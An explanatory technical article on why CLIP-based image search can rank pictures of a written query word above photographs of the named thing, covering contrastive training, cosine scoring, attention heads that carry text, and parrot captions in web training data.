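# Query-word shortcuts in CLIP-based text-to-image search

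## How CLIP-based image search ranks pictures

Image search built on CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021, can rank pictures of the written word "cat" above photographs of cats when a user searches for "cat". PicCollage's *Distillation of CLIP model and other experiments*, a blog post from the makers of a photo-collage app, describes this result from trials that year. It is an example of a query-word shortcut, in which the system scores a picture highly because the picture displays the query word. A word image displays the query word without showing the thing it names, and a depicting image shows the thing. The gallery is the set of pictures that the system searches.

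A CLIP-based image search computes one score for each picture and sorts the pictures by it, without checking whether they contain what the query names. In a search for "cat", a cat in a picture raises its score, and so does the written word "cat". This is because CLIP's image network can match a picture of a word with photographs of what the word describes, as Torralba, Materzyńska and Bau found in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022).

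### Training, indexing and lookup

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be thought of as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP versions, uses 512 dimensions.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million pictures and their accompanying texts from the web. To cover many subjects, they looked for texts containing any of 500,000 search terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. In this contrastive training, each step computes the similarity of every picture to every caption in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true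 pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. The researchers used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared over a billion picture-caption combinations.

The training loss (the quantity that training drives down) has two halves. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, explains them as matching along the rows of the table and matching along its columns. One half measures how well the similarities pick out the right caption for each picture. The other measures how well they pick out the right picture for each caption. For caption tⱼ and its picture xⱼ, this second half is

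loss = −log [ exp(α · s(tⱼ, xⱼ)) / Σᵢ exp(α · s(tⱼ, xᵢ)) ]

where s is the similarity, the sum runs over all pictures in the batch, and α is a learned multiplier that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. This is already a small text-to-image search. The loss falls whenever the right picture pulls ahead of the others, whether that picture shows what the caption names or has the caption's words printed on it.

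The two encoders share no computation before the final comparison, so a search provider can embed the whole gallery before anyone types a query. In *The Photo Gap* (2026), a test of fashion search, embedding 70,103 pictures took four minutes with ViT-B/32 and twelve with the larger ViT-L/14. An embedding of 512 four-byte numbers takes up about 2 kilobytes, so a million pictures need about 2 gigabytes of storage. Online shops can also embed their pictures in advance. *Beyond Text* (2026) describes a product search that incorporates each item's photographs into its stored vector, which adds no work at search time.

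The text encoder embeds the query, and the system finds the closest stored picture embeddings, a step called nearest-neighbor lookup, and returns those pictures in order of similarity. *Zero Shot Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) reports an average of 45 milliseconds per query for the whole process, over about 10,000 pictures on a data-center GPU. Very large services often use an approximate lookup, which skips most of the comparisons and occasionally misses a close neighbor. *The Photo Gap* avoided that error by using exact lookup, which computes every similarity. Exact lookup doesn't prevent the query-word shortcut, because it still returns a word image first if that image has the highest score.

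Indexing in advance also means that the picture's embedding exists before the query does, so the query cannot direct the image encoder towards the cat in a photo or the lettering on a mug. Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022), in *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, point out that rewording the text changes only the text embedding.

### The score

The similarity that CLIP uses, in training and in search, is cosine similarity: the dot product of two embeddings after scaling each to length one. For a query q with embedding t and a picture x with embedding v,

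s(q, x) = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

Here t · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖t‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real CLIP scores occupy a narrow part of that range. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used ViT-B/32 to grade image captions. They never observed a negative score, and the scores generally fell between roughly 0 and 0.4. Even at 0.4, the picture and text embeddings are about 66 degrees apart. Part of the reason is probably the modality gap, a measurable separation between picture embeddings and text embeddings that *Cross the Gap* (2025) traces to the contrastive loss.

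Low scores do no harm in themselves, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Hessel and colleagues multiply the cosine by 2.5 to stretch it over the range from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the order of the pictures. *CourseTimeQA* (2025), a benchmark for searching lecture videos, ranks by the raw cosine and leaves out the temperature, the scaling factor that CLIP uses in training.

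In this example, a gallery holds three pictures and the query is "cat". The scores below are illustrative and fall in the range that Hessel and colleagues saw.

| Picture | Score for "cat" | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card reading "cat" | 0.30 | 1 |
| Photo of a cat | 0.27 | 2 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.20 | 3 |

The photo of the cat is a good match for the query and scores well above the dog, but it ranks below the card because its score is 0.03 lower. If the gallery held fifty such cards and fifty such photos, the same gap would fill the first page of results with lettered cards.

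A difference of a few hundredths is also large in CLIP's training. With the multiplier α at its cap of 100, a gap of 0.03 becomes a gap of 3 in the exponent, so the card gets about 20 times (e³) the weight of the photo.

Short search queries are unusual inputs for CLIP's text encoder. Elliott, Hamer and Clark (2024) note in *Designing Interfaces for Multimodal Vector Search Applications* that people often search with one or two words, whereas CLIP models learn from captions. Radford and colleagues found that single-word texts were relatively rare in their training data. A query such as "cat" doesn't indicate that the user wants a photograph. On ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark, adding that context by replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a ..." improved accuracy by 1.3%.

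### Measuring a ranking

The usual measure of a search system is Recall@k, the share of queries for which a correct picture appears among the first k results. Elsewhere in information retrieval, "recall" means the share of all relevant items that a search finds. To compute Recall@5, *Optimizing CLIP Models for Image Retrieval with Maintained Joint-Embedding Alignment* (2024) checks whether the picture that belongs to a text is among the top five results. Acc@k, which is common in product search, is the same kind of measure, with a product as the correct result.

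In the three-picture gallery, Recall@1 for "cat" is 0 and Recall@2 is 1 when only the photo counts as correct. If the people who labeled the gallery also accepted the card, Recall@1 would be 1 and the scores would no longer show the failure.

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on two collections of captioned everyday photographs without training it on either. Each query was a caption, and the correct result was the photo it described.

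| Collection | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flickr30K | 68.7% | 90.6% | 95.2% |
| COCO (5,000 test pictures) | 37.8% | 62.4% | 72.2% |

Caption-style queries are full descriptions, and they make the system look better than it does with the queries people type. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which Recall@1 fell fivefold when conceptual queries replaced caption-style ones.

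*CAPTOR* (2026) compares its own method with CLIP's ranking of 5,000 COCO pictures for each of 77 single terms. Under CLIP, a picture containing the term ranked above one without it about 90% of the time. If 100 of the 5,000 pictures contain the term, then at that rate each of them has, on average, about 475 pictures without the term ranked above it. The top ten may still all contain the term, because an average over the whole gallery is a poor guide to the first few results.

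### Ranking and classification

Much of the evidence about written words and CLIP comes from classification, where the comparison runs the other way. A classifier takes one picture, scores it against several label texts and returns the best label. A search takes one text, scores it against many pictures and returns the best pictures. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the switch as replacing a dictionary of label embeddings with a dictionary of picture embeddings. The formula for the score is the same, but the two tasks depend on different inequalities:

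- Classification calls picture x a cat if s("cat", x) > s("dog", x).
- Search puts picture x above picture y if s("cat", x) > s("cat", y).

CLIP can choose the right word for each photo and still rank photos wrongly for a given word, and the reverse is also possible. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on 100 photos of dogs and 100 of people in *Towards Alleviating Text-to-Image Retrieval Hallucination for CLIP in Zero-shot Learning*. When CLIP had to choose between "dog" and "person" for each photo, it was right 99.5% of the time. But when they ranked all 200 photos by their scores for "person", many photos of dogs ranked above photos of people.

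They attribute this to scores covering different ranges for different pictures. In one case, one image region's lowest score was higher than another's highest score over the same set of texts. A picture that scores high against every text has an advantage over other pictures in a search. This doesn't affect a classifier, because it compares labels for a single picture and the advantage applies equally to all of them.

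The cat example can show both directions, with a second query and a fourth picture. These scores are illustrative too.

| Picture | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card reading "cat" | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Photo of a cat | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Photo of a dog with a note reading "cat" | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.20 | 0.27 |

A classifier labels both plain photos correctly. It also labels the card "cat", which few people would call an error, but the search for "cat" still ranks the card first. The note on the dog changes the classifier's answer from "dog" to "cat", but the search still ranks that picture below the real cat.

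Adding a misleading note like this is a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reviews evidence on how these attacks affect classification. Goh and colleagues, who first described the effect, stuck handwritten labels on objects, and CLIP classified each object as whatever its label named. In the later SCAM benchmark, such attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models.

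These results are good evidence that written words in a picture can change its score substantially. They don't establish how often pictures containing the query word outrank pictures of what it names, which also depends on how the rest of the gallery scores.

### Wanting the thing or wanting the writing

People who search for "cat" usually want pictures of the animal, but those who search for a brand name, the wording of a sign or a phrase from a half-remembered screenshot want pictures that show those words. Finding such pictures is a separate research task, which Gómez, Mafla and colleagues (2018) define in *Single Shot Scene Text Retrieval* as returning all images that contain the queried text.

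Many queries fall between the two. *StacMR* (Mafla, Rezende and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a caption that names a restaurant, where two pictures fit the rest of the description equally well and only the name on display distinguishes them. The paper concludes that the importance of text in a picture depends on the query. Its data suggest that people describing a photo mostly leave its text out. Of 10,683 captioned photos with legible printed text, only 1,738 (16%) had any word of that text in one of their five captions.

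A single query can also require both recognizing an object and reading a name. In *STARE*, Tokura, Korekata and colleagues (2026) work on robots that fetch household objects. One user asks for the toothpaste from the shelf that holds a particular brand of witch hazel, so the robot has to recognize the toothpaste and read the brand name. Tokura and colleagues note that cosine similarity does not directly capture exact matches between a name in the query and the text in a picture. So the shortcut is not a dependable text search either. In PicCollage's trial, even a picture of the word "Gat" scored higher than the picture of a real cat for the query "cat".

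CLIP gives the query "apple" one embedding, whether the user wants fruit or a logo, and gives each picture one embedding as well. The score has no separate term for what the user meant. Menon and colleagues collected photographs that had both an object label and a readable word, and checked whether the label or the word was closer to the picture's embedding. The object label was closer in 50.3% of the test pictures and the written word in 49.7%.

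Despite the even split overall, most pictures leaned strongly toward one of their two texts. It was hard to guess which one by eye, and some pictures with large, obvious scenes leaned toward a small, minor piece of text. A picture's lean is fixed when it is indexed, so it is the same whether a user is searching for the object or the words.

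## How the image encoder reads a written word

In ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, the image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into squares and repeatedly mixes information between them. It has no separate component for reading text, so the lettering on a mug goes through the same operations as the mug. The encoder's ability to read comes entirely from training.

### From pixels to one vector

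ViT-B/32 cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide and high, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. It also adds a summary token, which most papers call the class token or CLS token, that doesn't come from any part of the picture. *[CLS] Token is All You Need for Zero-Shot Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes it as a learnable vector that joins the patch tokens before the first layer. At that point it is the same for every picture. The embedding is made from this token, so any information about the picture in the embedding has to enter the token as it passes through the layers.

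It does so through attention heads. The ViT-B models have 12 layers with 12 heads each. For every token, a head computes a set of weights over all the tokens, which add up to 1, and passes on a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Patch tokens exchange information in this way too, so a word can straddle several patches and still be legible to the network. For the summary token, the update from one layer's heads is

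update = Σₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢ · Wₕxᵢ

where xᵢ is token i (after a rescaling step), aₕᵢ is the weight that head h gives it, and Wₕ is a matrix that determines what head h passes on. Because the update is a plain sum, *TraceCLIP* (2026) splits it into one term for each patch and head. It then puts each patch's share through CLIP's final projection, which makes the share directly comparable with a text embedding.

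The attention weights let a small piece of text have a large effect. Suppose the word "cat" covers 2 of the 49 patches in a photo of a kitchen. A head that spreads its attention evenly takes about 4% of its mixture from those two patches, while a head that responds to lettering might take 80%. This may be why Menon and colleagues found pictures whose embeddings leaned toward a minor piece of text despite a large, obvious scene.

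After the heads, each layer has a small network called an MLP block that processes every token separately. After the last layer, the encoder projects the summary token into the shared space, which gives the 512 numbers that a search system stores. The encoder discards the patch tokens, so the index has no separate record of which words were in the picture.

### One unit for a spider and the word "spider"

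Goh, Olah and colleagues published the first account of what CLIP does with written words, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, in March 2021. They credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. They studied single units in the network by finding the pictures in a dataset that activated each unit most, and by generating artificial pictures that activated it as strongly as possible.

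According to OpenAI's announcement, one unit in CLIP responded to pictures of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to Spider-Man, the superhero from the comics. The researchers called such units multimodal neurons, after human brain cells that respond to a similar range of inputs. The best-known of those cells responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Another unit in CLIP responded to piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating that unit.

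These units suggest that the query-word shortcut occurs because a written word and the thing it names activate the same unit, which gives them similar embeddings. But an embedding depends on many units, and others may respond to only one of the two. The spider unit also has no direct counterpart in ViT-B/32, because it was found in RN50x4, a ResNet, which passes small filters over the picture instead of cutting it into patches as ViT-B/32 does.

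### Spelling without meaning

Torralba and colleagues tested whether CLIP's ViT-B/32 model can read. They made 20,000 pictures of single English words and 20,000 of nonsense strings of three to eight random letters, all on a white background. Then they gave CLIP a text string and checked whether the closest picture was the one showing that string, which is ordinary image search over a gallery of word images. They also ran the test in reverse, from picture to text. In a later experiment, they printed words on ImageNet photographs and looked for the matching string among 20,258 candidates.

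| Given | To find | Real words | Nonsense strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text string | Picture of that string | 91.46% | 79.19% |
| Picture of a string | The text string | 76.38% | 61.77% |
| Photo with a string printed on it | The text string | 62.57% | 48.52% |

Random guessing would succeed about once in 20,000 tries. Nonsense strings such as "feayv" are more informative than the real words because they name nothing that could be photographed. CLIP had most likely never seen these strings in a picture, so a match has to come from the letters. The text encoder must carry information about letters as well. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) explains that this encoder splits its input into subwords, which probably helps because an unfamiliar string still arrives as familiar fragments. Real words did about 12 points better in the search direction, so familiarity or meaning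 gives some advantage, but CLIP can match strings without either.

To test whether the image encoder connects a written word with its meaning, Torralba and colleagues left out the text encoder. They rendered the name of every category in two photo collections as a picture, embedded those pictures with the image encoder, and matched each photograph to the closest word picture. A photo of a playground, for example, should be closest to the picture of the word "playground". The match was correct for 15.58% of photographs in Places365, a collection of scenes, and 10.58% in ImageNet. Guessing would give about 0.27% with the 365 scene categories and 0.1% with ImageNet's 1,000, so the image encoder does connect written names with what they describe. But the connection is weak compared with giving CLIP the category names as ordinary text, which got 37.25% right in Places365 and 56.72% in ImageNet.

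The gap between 91% on the spelling test and 15% on the meaning test probably comes partly from what CLIP had to compare. Its training rewards comparing a text with a picture, as in the spelling test, but never required it to compare two pictures, as in the meaning test.

A further experiment gives better evidence that spelling and object recognition are separate. Torralba and colleagues trained a projection, a matrix that condenses the 512 numbers of an embedding into fewer, to match pictures of strings with the strings themselves. It worked best with only 64 numbers. A version trained with a single spelling objective and no penalty for recognizing objects raised accuracy on pictures of nonsense strings from 61.88% to 87.58%, while accuracy on ImageNet objects fell from 56.72% to 0.99%. So the directions that encode spelling contain almost no information about objects. (A "forget to spell"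 projection does the opposite and is one of the proposed remedies.) The finding also holds reasonably well for real photographs. On cropped photographs of words, with 1,000 candidate words, a 64-number projection trained with more of the spelling objectives got 64.56% right, against 69.43% for the full embedding.

The unmodified embedding of a photo with a word on it contains information about both the word and the photographed object. From such photos, CLIP found the matching picture of the word 98.87% of the time when the word was real, and the same photo without the word 89.97% of the time. However, its accuracy at recognizing the object by name dropped from 56.72% to 33.04% when a string was added to the photo. Information about the object remains in the embedding, but the string moves the embedding far enough to change which text is closest.

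### Whether a written "dog" resembles a photographed dog

Psychologists test whether words and pictures share a representation in people by asking them to name the category of a pictured object when a conflicting word is printed on the picture. The word slows their answers, and the delay is longer when the word is close in meaning to the object. For example, "cat" interferes with recognizing a dog more than "chair" does. The usual explanation is that the word and the picture activate the same store of meanings.

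*Language-Biased Image Classification* (Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a word printed on a picture changes how CLIP classifies it. The researchers printed each of 150 words in the center of each of 274 pictures, in red with a white border, which gave 41,100 test pictures. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". CLIP classified each picture by broad or specific category. The researchers counted how often the added word changed CLIP's answer for the plain picture, and how often the new answer agreed with the word.

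| Labels to choose from | Printed word | Answer changed | New answer agreed with the word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | Broad | 92.77% | 99.28% |
| Specific | Specific | 73.97% | 93.49% |
| Specific | Broad | 41.24% | 45.70% |
| Broad | Specific | 28.29% | 36.30% |

In the first two rows, the printed word was one of the labels, so spelling alone could produce the change. In the last two rows, the printed word was not a label. For example, when the picture had "dog" printed on it and the labels were broad categories, an answer of "animal" required some link through meaning. Multiplying the last row's two figures shows that this happened in about 10% of cases. This effect of meaning is real but much smaller than the effect of an exact match.

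Unlike people, CLIP was not disrupted more by a conflicting word when the word was related to the picture. Lemesle and colleagues used word vectors from a separate language model to measure how close in meaning each printed word was to CLIP's original answer. The typical closeness was about the same whether or not the answer had changed.

Lemesle and colleagues also compared the embeddings of 156 of the pictures with one another, before and after printing the same word on all of them. The word made all the embeddings more alike. If CLIP represented the word "animal" the way it represents animals, the word should have affected pictures of animals differently from pictures of other things, but it didn't, and "person" produced much the same pattern as "animal". They conclude that the image encoder recognizes the written word as a word but doesn't represent it the way it represents the pictured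 thing.

A word's meaning still had some effect on how many answers it changed. In a small follow-up, the word "animal" changed 57.66% of answers, two invented words resembling it changed 26.64% and 28.46%, and a jumble of consonants ("mzwxnmsczp") changed 18.25%.

A CLIP-type image encoder can capture some of the meaning of written text as well as its shapes. In *MIEB*, Xiao, Chung and colleagues (2025) rendered sentences as pictures and compared the similarity of their embeddings with people's ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in rank order, EVA-CLIP, a large CLIP-type model, averaged 71.99 on the English tests, while DINOv2 and MoCo-v3, two image encoders trained without any text, scored 12.98 and 14.31. Spelling probably accounts for part of EVA-CLIP's score, since sentences with similar meanings often share words, but an encoder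 that scores this high still places written sentences roughly according to their meaning, at least relative to one another.

These results are compatible, because a search never compares the word image with the depicting image. It compares each of them with the query. Suppose the card reading "dog" and the photo of a dog both have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the query embedding t. With all vectors scaled to length one, they are

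card = 0.3t + r₁  and  photo = 0.3t + r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the parts at right angles to t. The similarity between the two pictures is 0.3² + r₁ · r₂. If the remaining parts have nothing in common, that comes to 0.09. Real picture embeddings have more in common than this because of the modality gap, but the point stands: two pictures can match a query equally well without being much like each other. The shortcut doesn't need a shared representation of the word and the thing.

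### The heads that carry text into the summary token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where information about written words enters the summary token. They printed a wrong category name at a random position on each picture in a 100-category subset of ImageNet. At every layer of five CLIP models, they then trained two simple classifiers on the summary token, one to identify the pictured object and one to identify the printed word.

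Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, then climbed steeply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in every model. The gains came from the attention heads, while the MLP blocks tended to lower accuracy slightly.

To find out which heads were responsible, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with little or no text and added some at the bottom center of each. Since they knew which patches contained the lettering, they could compute a score for every head:

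T = Σₓ (attention to text patches in x) / (attention to all patches in x)

where the sum runs over the pictures x, and attention means the weights that the head uses to update the summary token. In ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the lettering. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network, and the word classifier's accuracy began its steep climb only after the layers with those heads.

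The highest-scoring head, in layer 6, also reacted to text already present in the original ImageNet pictures. Its total attention to patches was low for one group of these pictures and high for another, and the researchers found incidental text, such as watermarks and copyright tags, in the high group. When a picture has no text, this head seems to put most of its attention on the summary token and so takes little information from the picture.

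A high score shows only that a head attends to lettering, so Hufe and colleagues also tested whether such heads affect CLIP's answers. They went through the heads in order of score and selected those that made CLIP more resistant to misleading words when switched off, as long as accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. This left 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and at most about 10% of the heads in any of the five models. For these heads, they set the weight on the summary token to a value α and rescaled the weights on the patches to add up to 1 − α. As they raised α from 0 to 1, the printed word influenced the classification less and less. Because the picture and labels stayed the same, this is good evidence that the written word reaches the summary token through these heads.

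Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They selected heads from the last fifth of the layers in five CLIP models. On a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading words, ViT-H/14 gave the printed word as its answer 42.0% of the time. After they cut the selected heads off from the patches, as setting α to 1 does, it did so 14.4% of the time. The rate didn't fall to zero, so some of the text probably gets through elsewhere.

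In a later paper, the same group criticizes the attention score. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, point out that a head may give a text patch a lot of weight and still pass on something other than the word. Their alternative takes a feature that the head can write, meaning a direction in its output, and measures how much each patch contributes to it:

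contribution of patch i = aᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)

Here aᵢ is the attention weight, gᵢ is how strongly the patch's content points along the feature, and ḡ is the attention-weighted average of g over all tokens. A patch whose gᵢ equals ḡ contributes nothing, however much attention it gets. This criticism applies more to how Dyslexify ranks the heads than to its causal check, which doesn't require a perfect ranking.

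With this measure, the group found late heads whose features respond mostly to text and others whose features respond mostly to objects, with many heads in between. The text features responded to product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques, in pictures that had nothing else in common. One feature grouped pictures containing "Tamron" and "Tabor", two names with similar spellings. Different heads also seem to respond to different words. In ViT-B/16, one head picked up the word "cauliflower" on a picture of a boar but not "pot" on a picture of a melon, while another head picked up "pot" more clearly than "cauliflower". *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), an earlier attempt to describe heads in words, suggests how mixed a head can be. Its list for one late head of a ViT-L model has "A photo with the letter K" next to "Urban nostalgia".

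It is less clear what these heads do with the letters. When the group replaced the real words in its test pictures with scrambled characters, the ranking of heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.978) and was similar in ViT-H/14 (0.794). The method therefore finds heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. The heads may still use spelling, and the word classifiers in Dyslexify could hardly have passed 99% if the encoder had lost it. But how the encoder gets from strokes to a particular word is still mostly unexplained.

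### Matching a query by spelling alone

Anything an attention head adds in the direction of the query embedding raises an image's score. For the query "cat", that contribution can come from the animal in a photo or from the word "cat" written on a card, and the score alone does not show which.

The nonsense strings show that the second route works even when the word has no meaning. CLIP hasn't learned what a newly invented brand's product looks like, but a query for the brand name can still find a picture of a package that displays it. The same ability lets a card reading "cat" match the query "cat" without any visual evidence of a cat. The match doesn't have to be exact, since "Gat" was close enough to "cat" in PicCollage's trial. The reading tests don't measure how large an advantage word images have over photographs, because every competing picture in the gallery was also a word image.

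## How web captions teach the encoder to read

CLIP's training data had no labels for the words in its pictures, but many web captions repeat those words. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) call these "parrot captions" in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* and argue that CLIP learned text spotting, the ability to detect and read words in a picture, from them.

One such caption is "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug", whose first four words are the slogan on the mug. In contrastive training, the encoders have to match this caption to its picture from among thousands. Recognizing a frosted mug narrows the choice to the mugs in the batch, but spotting the words "Sheep Trainer" almost certainly identifies the right picture.

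Once the slogan has settled the match, the pair has little left to teach. Let p be the fraction inside the logarithm of the training loss, meaning the share of the total weight that goes to the right picture. The loss is then −log p, and its upward push on the true pair's score is

push = α(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the push is half its maximum, and at p = 0.99 it is 1% of its maximum. If the slogan alone brings p to 0.99, this pair gives the encoder almost no further push to recognize a mug. The encoder has to learn about mugs from other pairs, such as photos of plain mugs with descriptive captions.

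Training on web captions also explains how an image of a word and an image of the thing it names can match the same query. Some captions containing "elephant" belong to photographs of elephants, and others to book covers with "elephant" in the title. Training moves the embeddings of both kinds of image towards those of their captions, so both score well for "elephant".

### Parrot captions in LAION-2B

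OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Lin and colleagues studied LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion picture-caption pairs from the web. LAION-2B is the training set for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They ran optical character recognition (OCR) on 1.99 billion of the pictures and compared the words it found in each picture with the words in its caption.

The program found text in 54.6% of the pictures. In 61% of those, or a third of the whole collection, the caption shared at least one word with the picture. (The introduction to the 2023 version gives a figure of over 90%, which doesn't fit the paper's own counts. Lin and colleagues corrected it in the version published at the ECCV conference in 2024.)

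Some captions probably share a word with their picture only by coincidence, because the published matching procedure doesn't exclude words like "the" and "of". A more informative measure is the share of caption words that also appear in the picture, which was 15% across all pairs and 28% among pictures with text. These figures count only exact matches, so they miss words that the OCR program misread. Allowing for spelling errors raises them to 30% and 56%.

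Most parrot captions repeat only a few words, but many consist almost entirely of words in the picture. These captions accompanied pictures of posters, book covers, advertisements and presentation slides. When Lin and colleagues sorted the collection into 100 groups of similar-looking pictures, every group contained some pictures with text.

LAION-2B's makers probably increased the share of parrot captions by accident. They scored every pair with OpenAI's CLIP and discarded those with a cosine similarity below 0.28. Repeating a word shown in the picture raises a caption's score, so parrot captions were more likely to pass the filter, and OpenCLIP learns from the pairs that remain. CC12M, a smaller collection whose makers selected pairs by written rules instead of CLIP scores, has fewer parrot captions. Lin and colleagues found text in 37% of its pictures, and 6% of its caption words exactly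 matched text in the picture. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the CLIP filter, because the written rules may have changed the captions in other ways.

The researchers compared how well different models spot text by drawing common words on plain backgrounds and measuring the similarity between each picture and its word. The average was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. This is consistent with the filter having strengthened the tendency to match text, but two models can use different ranges of scores, so the gap is little help in predicting how far images of words would outrank photographs in either model.

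CLIP can evidently learn to read from ordinary web captions, without the filter. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from another web collection, DataComp, averaged 0.338 on the same test, and one trained on 128 million averaged 0.268. The models Lin and colleagues compared were also more sensitive to words that captions and pictures in LAION-2B share than to caption words in general, which suggests that parrot captions are the source of this ability.

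### Erasing the words

If printed words raise CLIP's scores, erasing them should lower the scores. Lin and colleagues tested this with inpainting, which fills an area of a picture using the pixels around it. In one version they erased all the text the OCR program had found, and in another they erased only the words that also appeared in the caption. They scored each altered picture against its original caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

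Inpainting also damages the picture, which could lower the score by itself. As a control, the researchers erased parts of each picture using the outlines of text from other pictures. This causes similar damage but leaves the words mostly intact.

| Pictures | Mean similarity to caption |
| --- | --- |
| Without text | 0.3223 |
| With text, unaltered | 0.3358 |
| All text erased | 0.2974 |
| Control for erasing all text | 0.3260 |
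| Only words shared with the caption erased | 0.2993 |
| Control for erasing shared words | 0.3341 |

Erasing only the shared words lowered the average score by 0.037, while the control lowered it by 0.002. So about 0.035 of the score came from those words, slightly more than the gap that put the card above the cat in the three-picture gallery. Erasing the rest of the text as well made hardly any further difference, so the text raised the score mainly by repeating words from the caption. In a search, the query takes the caption's place.

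Larger lettering didn't usually produce a higher score, and even small words could dominate it. This is consistent with how attention heads can concentrate on a few image patches.

The average effect of words in a picture on its score is probably exaggerated in LAION-2B. The dataset includes only pairs that scored at least 0.28, so it overrepresents pictures whose words raised their scores above that threshold. For example, a pair that scores 0.30 would have been excluded if removing the words from its picture lowered the score by 0.035, to 0.265.

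In CC12M, which has no such cutoff, the average score fell only from 0.302 to 0.291 when Lin and colleagues erased all the text. They take this as a sign that its captions depend less on words in the pictures. But these averages cover the whole collection, and 63% of its pictures had no text to erase. If those pictures kept their original scores, the drop among the remaining 37% was about 0.03, which is not far below the figure for LAION-2B. They also did not control for inpainting damage in this case. CC12M clearly has fewer parrot captions, but it is much less clear whether a word repeated from the picture affects the score less than it does in LAION-2B.

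Some pictures scored higher after the researchers erased their text. The name "EMILY" on a bag, for example, has little to do with what the picture shows, and watermarks can interfere in the same way. In a search engine, irrelevant lettering can push a good picture of a bag down the results for "bag", which is the opposite problem to the query-word shortcut. Brand logos and slogans, however, are often what the picture is about, so erasing them removes real content.

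### Training on selected captions

The erasing test shows what a trained CLIP model responds to, but not whether parrot captions cause that response. To find out, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different selections from LAION-2B, keeping the number of pairs and the training settings the same. They tested the models on DataComp's 38-task benchmark. The table gives the average score on its retrieval tasks for models with an RN50 (a ResNet) or ViT-B image encoder, trained on 3 million or 12 million pairs.

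| Training pictures | RN50, 3M | ViT-B, 3M | RN50, 12M | ViT-B, 12M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.354 | 0.299 |
| No pictures with text | 0.232 | 0.164 | 0.361 | 0.318 |
| Only pictures with text | 0.139 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.172 |

The RN50 model trained only on 3 million pictures with text scored 40% lower than the one trained on pictures without text. The gap was larger for object recognition, where its ImageNet accuracy was 7.1%, against 22.8%. But the models trained only on pictures with text were better at spotting words than those trained on a random selection or on pictures without text.

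Most of the drop in retrieval scores seems to come from captions that repeat the text in their pictures. When every training picture contained text but no caption repeated any of it, the RN50 model trained on 3 million pairs scored 0.229 on retrieval, almost as high as when the pictures contained no text. The score fell to 0.110 when at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the picture, and to 0.074 when all of them did.

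Part of this decline may have other causes. Captions that consist entirely of printed words tend to be short, and they probably accompany posters and book covers more often than everyday photographs. A model trained mainly on book covers would do badly at finding photographs even if it had never learned to read. The researchers didn't hold the subject of the pictures constant, so their results don't separate the effect of subject from the effect of learning to read.

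In another experiment, Lin and colleagues used the erasing test to choose training data, grouping pairs by how far their CLIP scores fell when the shared words were erased. RN50 models trained on pairs whose scores rose averaged 0.171 on retrieval, while those trained on pairs whose scores fell by at least 0.3 averaged 0.058. Yet the second group had the higher average CLIP score before erasing, 0.380 against 0.326. A dataset builder who keeps the pairs with the highest CLIP scores may therefore be keeping some of the least useful ones.

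Retrieval suffered much less with CC12M. An RN50 model trained on 3 million of its pairs scored 0.248 on retrieval when none of the training pictures contained text and 0.232 when all of them did. The model trained only on pictures with text still learned to read, averaging 0.220 on the word-picture test against 0.121 for the other. This suggests a model can learn to spot words without losing much of its ability to find photographs, at least when fewer captions depend on spotting them.

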